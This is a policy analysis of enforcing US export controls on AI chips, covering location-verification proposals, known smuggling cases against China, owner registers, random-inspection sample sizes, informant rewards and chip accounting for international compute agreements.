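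Nvidia also says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. Hackers could exploit a hidden way to control a chip, and customers might choose another supplier to avoid it. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This overstates the clause it quotes, which only rules out reading the bill as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence (a block on use outside a set area). Nvidia could still choose to add one. Under the clause, though, the Commerce Department could not use the bill to demand the leases in 5G CATS, which are both a kill switch and a geofence.

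Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. A server in Singapore might be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. The point about context is right for rented chips but much weaker for smuggled ones, because a restricted chip in Shenzhen needs investigating whatever its use. Response-time checks also do not require real-time tracking, since one good reply a week would be enough to show that a chip had not moved to China for long.

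Compliance also burdens honest businesses. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who have already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was talking mainly about the November licence rule, and said he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues more generally that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where chips are. That would benefit the industry, but the provisions that Rehman quotes don't oblige BIS to do so.

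In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The regulator's reference to unnamed experts is weak evidence that the H20 had either feature. Supporters of tracking can reply that a response-time check measures only a delay and gives no access to the data on a chip.

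But the regulator's concern about the future is reasonable. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early American proposal for response-time checks, suggested that regulators might eventually lock or slow chips in restricted places. 5G CATS is a design for doing that. A Chinese company that can lawfully buy an H200 may well wonder whether a location check is only the first step, because a promise in one American law would not bind the next Congress. This gives Beijing another reason to favour Chinese chips, although it was holding back H200 imports anyway.

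A response-time check poses little privacy risk to companies that own chips. Transformer notes that it does not reveal an exact location. An estimate accurate to 20 miles gives BIS less information than the street address already in the export papers. However, whoever runs the landmark servers would learn when each chip was online, and competitors would want to know how many chips a company is using. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence raises more privacy questions, because it also collects data on how the machines are working and Nvidia runs the service.

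Many restricted gaming cards are in people's homes, so locating one to within 20 miles would reveal roughly where its owner lives. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting 5G CATS to data centres and business sites. The Commerce Department could do the same, but smugglers could then keep sending gaming cards, like those in the Earthmade case, without any location check.

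## What monitoring could have caught

A location check is useful only if somebody has recorded where the chip should be, and in most of the known cases nobody had. The cases differ in who held the chips when sellers and officials lost track of them, and in how the problem was discovered.

| Case and legal status | Who held the chips when oversight lost them | Check that failed | How it came to light |
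|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston (guilty plea) | A company dormant for a decade | Lenovo's questions about the user | Agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta, and a tip later exposed the warehouses |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa (charges) | A Florida estate agency | The distributor's customer check, though prosecutors say the distributor took part | Not public |
| Southeast Asian buyer of Supermicro servers (one guilty plea; the founder denies the charges) | The buyer and its logistics company | Two company audits | Not public, though Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts |
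| Megaspeed (under investigation; denies wrongdoing) | Megaspeed, if any chips were diverted | Nvidia's certification and inventory checks | A BIS official saw boxed servers, and reporters later compared customs records with Nvidia's count |
| Gigabyte rack in Shanghai (origin of the diversion unknown) | A customer in Malaysia, or someone it supplied | An export licence | Chinese loan records |
| English's order for Thailand (charges) | Nobody, because the seller refused | None | The seller's suspicions and an anonymous tip |
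| INF Tech, Jakarta (lawful, according to lawyers) | Indosat, which kept them where it said | None applied | A newspaper investigation |

Tips, sellers' suspicions and third parties' paperwork exposed more of these cases than official inspections did. BIS's 2024 visit to Megaspeed raised doubts that BIS then could not resolve. These cases are a biased sample, though, because a scheme that left no paperwork and upset no employees is unlikely to be among them.

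Researchers at the think tank CNAS have proposed five measures that might have worked better. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposes random inspections backed by a register of owners. The 2025 paper by Grunewald and Fist adds a simpler register, location checks, more use of intelligence and records, and rewards for informants. The next table gives a rough judgement of whether each measure would have exposed the cases in which chips changed hands.

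| Case | Register of owners | Random inspections | Location checks | Screening of records | Informant rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global and Janford Realtor | No | No | Unlikely | Yes | Probably |
| Southeast Asian buyer | Only with inspections | Yes, if inspectors tested the servers | Yes, if the buyer had to switch them on | Perhaps | Probably |
| Megaspeed | Yes, by settling the count | Yes, if chips were missing | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, as reporters showed | Perhaps |
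| Gigabyte rack | Only with inspections | Unlikely, for one rack | Yes, if it was online | Yes, as reporters showed | Perhaps |
| INF Tech | No | No | No | Yes, but there was no breach to report | No |

### A register of owners

Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule that BIS could add to its regulations. It would require an owner who transferred or moved more than 100 controlled items in three months to report this to BIS by the end of the following month, if a foreign company or location was involved. The report would give each item's serial number, its new owner, and whoever runs the destination site. They modelled the draft on an existing rule for thermal imaging cameras, and they believe BIS could adopt it without a new law or a bigger budget. Owners would email spreadsheets to BIS, which is cheap, but someone would still have to read them.

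The draft has some gaps. It counts "items" in a category that includes whole computers, so 100 items could apparently mean 100 servers with 800 chips. It excludes leases. It also does not cover sales between two American companies, so Lenovo would not have had to report selling $160 million of chips to Hao Global. Hao Global would have had to report the export, but it was already lying on the shipping papers. BIS's powers mostly concern exports and transfers abroad, so a rule for large domestic sales would probably need an act of Congress.

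A register would have been most useful with Megaspeed. Bloomberg's count from customs records was 50,000 chips higher than Nvidia's, and the gap was open to dispute because neither list was complete. If every supplier had reported serial numbers to BIS, Megaspeed would have had to account for each chip on a single list. An auditor could also have used that list to see how many servers Supermicro's customer should have been able to show, wherever it kept them.

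Even if a smuggler makes a false entry in a register, investigators can check the person and address it lists. Without a register, the owner of a missing chip can say that he sold it years ago and has lost the buyer's details.

BIS may already be building part of a register unintentionally. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 licence requirement for five countries covers transfers within them as well as shipments to them, so a resale between two Malaysian companies can need a licence. Suppliers of the exempt American buyers have to file reports. If BIS put the serial numbers from the licence paperwork and these reports into one database, it would have a register for five countries without writing another rule.

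Chips that break or become obsolete need an entry as well. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, combines record-keeping for AI chips with verified disposal, much as inspectors confirm the destruction of chemical weapons. Without that check, an owner could report 1,000 working chips as scrap and sell them. Checking every disposal would be a lot of work. At the failure rate McNulty gives, about 9 per cent a year, 900,000 of 10 million chips would fail each year, although repairers could fix many of them. Nvidia already replaces faulty chips under warranty, so it could record the serial numbers of the ones it takes back. Government inspectors could then concentrate on large lots that owners say they have destroyed themselves.

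### How many machines an inspector has to check

Inspectors can learn whether many chips are missing by checking a random sample. If 10 per cent of a company's servers are missing, the chance that 29 servers picked at random are all present is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Twenty-nine checks therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing server. The number of checks needed is ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up, where *p* is the desired probability of finding a missing server and *f* is the share missing.

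| Share of servers missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 37% | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Detecting the biggest suspected diversions would have taken few checks. If half of the 2,107 servers in the August 2025 audit had been replicas, switching on five would almost certainly have exposed the scheme. The 50,000 disputed chips at Megaspeed are 37 per cent of its recorded imports. If all of them were gone, seven checks would probably have found at least one chip missing.

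The arithmetic holds only if the inspector chooses the machines and confirms that they work. If the buyer chooses, it can show 29 working servers and conceal that a thousand others are missing. The inspector also has to draw the sample from a complete list. If someone had sampled Megaspeed's chips from Nvidia's list of about 86,000, every chip in the sample might have been present, because the disputed 50,000 were not on the list. Checking 29 servers in one warehouse is also less reliable than checking 29 drawn from all of a company's sites, since smugglers tend to empty a whole site at once.

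The timing of inspections also matters. Grunewald and Fist retell a case from The Information, a technology news outlet, in which a broker set up a Malaysian shell company for a Chinese buyer of about 2,400 H100s. The broker gave the company a website and an email address, then rented data centre space to house the chips for a few weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. An inspector who arrived in those weeks could have tested every machine and found nothing wrong. A second visit, on a date the buyer could not predict, would have been harder to prepare for.

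In 2023, CNAS applied the same formula worldwide. Assuming 1 million exported chips, it calculated that about 230 checks would give 90 per cent confidence of noticing if 10,000 had gone missing within six months. That is about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounds to one chip in every 2,000. With 10 million chips abroad, BIS would need about 5,000 checks a year.

To save money, owners would post the chosen chip to one of 30 American commercial offices around the world, with a deadline too short for them to fetch it from China. Staff would check its identity, look for tampering and return it within a day or two. CNAS puts the cost at about $200 a chip plus $10.8 million a year in fixed costs, mostly for 33 staff. At 500 inspections a year, each would cost about $22,000, so a smaller operation would make sense at first, and CNAS thinks a pilot could cost less than $1 million. BIS could gain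 the legal authority for inspections by granting export licences freely on condition that owners take part.

Mailing a chip to BIS for inspection was more practical in 2023 than it is now. An A100 on a card is easy to remove, but many newer chips sit in racks of 72 that work as a single machine, and owners would not want to take a rack apart. For those racks, BIS would have to send an inspector or rely on location checks.

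Location checks let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) check where every compatible chip is, instead of only a sample. Grunewald and Fist suggest that buyers abroad should prove where their chips are within a month of shipment, and that BIS could make this a licence condition under its existing powers. BIS already attaches technical conditions to H200 licences for China. A one-month deadline would have forced Megaspeed and Supermicro's customer to unpack their servers or explain why they hadn't. It would also cause trouble for honest companies whose data centres weren't ready on time, so BIS would need to allow extensions and visit the companies that kept asking for them.

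### Records that somebody else keeps

In several of these cases, the companies left traces in records before anyone investigated them. Janford Realtor, for example, was registered as an estate agency, and Megaspeed's imports appeared in customs data. An analyst in Washington could have found these records without any new legal power.

BIS does little of this work. Its Information Triage Unit gathers intelligence mainly to help officials decide on licence applications, and smugglers rarely apply for licences. Grunewald and Fist want a joint team of BIS and intelligence staff to map smuggling networks and warn of shipments in advance. The Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence could agree to set it up. To indicate the cost, they cite a proposal from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) to spend an extra $25 million on data, software and analysts at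 BIS.

False labels limit what analysts can learn from customs records. Smugglers in New Jersey declared AI chips as adapters, and others have relabelled shipments as tea or toys. A search for servers in customs data would miss all of them. With Russia, researchers could also trace the parts inside weapons that Ukrainian soldiers recovered, but nobody is bringing servers out of Chinese data centres for them to examine.

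Record searches also produce false alarms, because many honest companies share an office or grow very quickly. The searches are best used to decide where inspectors should go, and inspectors should visit a company that looks odd on paper before it is banned.

Nvidia could do some of this itself, since it knows more about its customers than BIS does. It is hiring a vice-president for "Global Intelligence/National Security" alongside its new compliance and security chiefs, and that person could compare Nvidia's sales with customs records, as Bloomberg did. But McGuire thinks the Megaspeed affair shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. That is a fair point, because Nvidia loses a sale each time its analysts correctly flag a buyer.

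### Paying informants

Rewards have perhaps the best record of the five measures in the known cases, even though nobody was offering much money. Tips helped investigators in New Jersey and in English's case, and the alleged scheme in Southeast Asia had about 100 potential informants.

A Senate bill from April 2025 would create a whistleblower programme for export violations, funded by fines. It would be similar to the programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion, an average of about $5 million each. Under the bill, informants could stay anonymous by working through a lawyer. BIS already offers rewards for some reports, but Grunewald and Fist consider them too weak to make much difference.

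Grunewald and Fist estimate that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million, so an informant might earn $20 million to $60 million. The programme would be open to foreigners, such as a warehouse worker in Malaysia. The SEC has received tips from at least 130 countries.

A front company with an empty bank account will never pay a $200 million fine, so the people best placed to report Hao Global might have earned very little from a share of its penalties. Someone who reported a rich server maker could earn enough to retire. Congress could fix this by letting the fund pay a minimum sum for each smuggled chip that agents recover, even if the owner can't pay a fine. Informants might also wait for a scheme to grow before reporting it, because a bigger fine means a bigger reward. Cutting the reward for each month of delay would discourage that, but officials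 would have trouble proving when an informant first knew about the scheme.

Grunewald and Fist would also let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as Americans already can when a company defrauds the government. In 2022, citizens brought roughly 70 per cent of the cases under that law. The Justice Department could take over a strong case or leave the citizen to pursue it. The proposal would need a new law, and it might attract weak suits against companies that would rather settle than argue about export rules in public. The reward programme therefore looks like the better place to start.

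Rewards only help if someone acts on the tips. Officers made the first arrest over English's order more than two years after BIS received the tip.

### Who would do the work

In 2025 BIS had a budget of $191 million and spent about $55 million of it on enforcement. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made more than twice that enforcement spending in profit from three reported deals. Six export control officers covered East, South and Southeast Asia, and in May 2024 the agency reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks worldwide in 2021, across all controlled products. CNAS's plan for 10 million exported chips would need five times as many checks for AI chips alone, which is why it relied so heavily on the post.

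The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for the 2026 fiscal year. Grunewald and Fist argue that the increase would pay for itself if BIS collected civil penalties on just 2,100 smuggled H100s a year. That assumes the violators can pay, like Seagate, which BIS fined $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, describes objections from both parties to proposed cuts to the agency's funding.

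Penalties have risen, but CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed at the same time. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also finds the Commerce Department engaging less with industry. This is a bad combination for the resale market, because larger fines do not help a disposal firm in Germany that wants to follow the rules but needs someone to explain them.

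Local authorities could do much more than six American officers can. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export, tranship or carry in transit high-performance AI chips of American origin, and traders must give 30 days' notice. Malaysian customs officers can therefore act under their own law, while BIS has no power to open shipments in Malaysia. The permit covers only chips that leave the country, so it doesn't apply to a server that stays in Johor and serves a customer in Shanghai.

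Singapore has relied on fraud law, which requires traders to be honest with their suppliers. In mid-November 2026 it was still reviewing the new American rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). CNAS suggested in 2023 that the United States should help such countries run their own end-use checks, perhaps in return for trade concessions. Singapore and Malaysia now have another reason to run these checks, because doing them well would be their best argument for getting off the November list.

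### Where the trade could go next

In 2023 CNAS named nine places where it most wanted local end-use checks. Four of them, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, are on the November list, which also includes Brazil. The November rule also restored licence requirements for older country groups, which included Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates when BIS extended its controls in 2023. The remaining three of the nine are India, the Philippines and Taiwan.

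India is the obvious candidate. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million over six months, so Indian traders have already run a route of this kind. India's technology industry is also large enough that a big order would look normal. Japan is another possibility. People in the trade told the Financial Times that merchants in Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia often shipped Supermicro servers or Nvidia processors to Hong Kong.

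Some of the trade will probably move, because a smuggler who only needs a company registration and a warehouse can set up almost anywhere. A buyer posing as a cloud company would find it harder to move, because it needs a data centre or a convincing plan for one, and Nvidia's staff may be more suspicious of a sudden $2 billion order from Manila than of one from Johor. New routes also take time to build and involve new people, some of whom may talk.

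The easiest place for smugglers to buy chips might be the United States, where domestic sales still need no licence. Adding India to the list would not have stopped Hao Global.

### What would count as success

CNAS hoped in 2023 that enforcement could hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, far fewer than one AI laboratory needs. Grunewald and Fist later estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 into China in 2024, and Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is twice that. Even the low end of Grunewald and Fist's 2024 range, 10,000 chips, is well above what CNAS hoped for, so by that standard the controls on smuggling have failed.

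CNAS's own inspection plan could not have confirmed success by that standard either. Its sample was large enough to detect 10,000 missing chips but too small to detect a few hundred. With 10 million chips abroad, detecting 500 missing chips would take about 92,000 checks a year. At CNAS's unit costs, those checks would cost roughly $47 million, most of BIS's enforcement budget in 2025.

A more modest aim is to prevent anyone in China from building a large cluster out of smuggled chips. Random inspections suit this aim because 10,000 missing chips leave a large shortfall, but smugglers can spread that shortfall by buying 500 chips from each of 20 owners and combining them in China. Each owner's loss might look like ordinary sloppiness. Only a register covering all 20 owners would reveal the pattern.

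Raising smugglers' costs is the aim that current enforcement seems closest to meeting. In late 2026, a B300 server cost a Chinese company about five times what it cost an American one, and the Chinese buyer risked losing its deposit. Part of that premium came from Beijing's own import restrictions, and high prices won't deter an army or a very rich company that will pay whatever a server costs. But they are a serious handicap for a commercial developer competing with American ones, and the US government can impose that handicap without knowing where every chip is.

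For export controls, preventing big clusters and raising costs would probably be enough, because the United States wants to stay ahead and can do so even if some chips leak. An international agreement to limit AI training would need much better accounting of chips.

### Agreements that count chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments agree on a limit to AI training and enforce it through the chips. A "Compute Pause Button" would stop training runs above a set size. The paper mentions 10²⁵ operations as an example of an initial ceiling for a single run. The plan relies on a global register of chips, a chain of custody for each one, checks on customers, and technical limits built into the hardware.

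A fairly small hidden stock of chips could exceed that ceiling. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. One per cent of them, 6,600 chips, could complete that many operations in about six weeks. They would draw less than five megawatts before cooling, so their electricity use might not stand out.

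China could therefore idle every chip it had declared and still train a forbidden model on undeclared ones. It might not intend to, but the United States could not tell. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so if China declared 400,000, American negotiators could not know whether that was all of them or a quarter.

Even the Chinese government may not know how many AI chips are in the country. Private companies hold them, and many have hidden them to avoid American sanctions. Before anyone could count the chips under an agreement, the owners would have to be persuaded to declare them, and they won't if registering a server leads to prosecution or a place on the Entity List. An amnesty for owners who declared their chips by a certain date would help, but it would also reward the smugglers' customers, which Congress would hate.

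China would have its own doubts about American chips. Grunewald and Fist's register would leave out sales inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. Those chips don't matter for catching smugglers, but a register that supports an agreement between rivals has to include them, and Chinese inspectors would presumably want to pick some at random to inspect. American companies that object to telling BIS where their chips are would object much more to Chinese inspections.

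The hidden stock becomes somewhat less important over time, because chips wear out and 6,600 H100s will fall further behind the newest machines. If smuggling stopped tomorrow, the chips already in China might matter little in five or six years. But better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect governments to revise the ceiling for that reason. Each time the ceiling comes down, fewer missing chips are needed to exceed it.

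Negotiators could set the limit above what the missing chips could do. If inspectors can account for all but 50,000 H100-equivalents, a limit on training runs that need millions of chips is still worth having, because the hidden stock could not reach it in a useful amount of time. A much lower limit would be unenforceable until inspectors could account for more of the chips. Registers and inspections introduced now to catch smugglers would reduce the number of chips that go missing, even if no one ever signs such an agreement.
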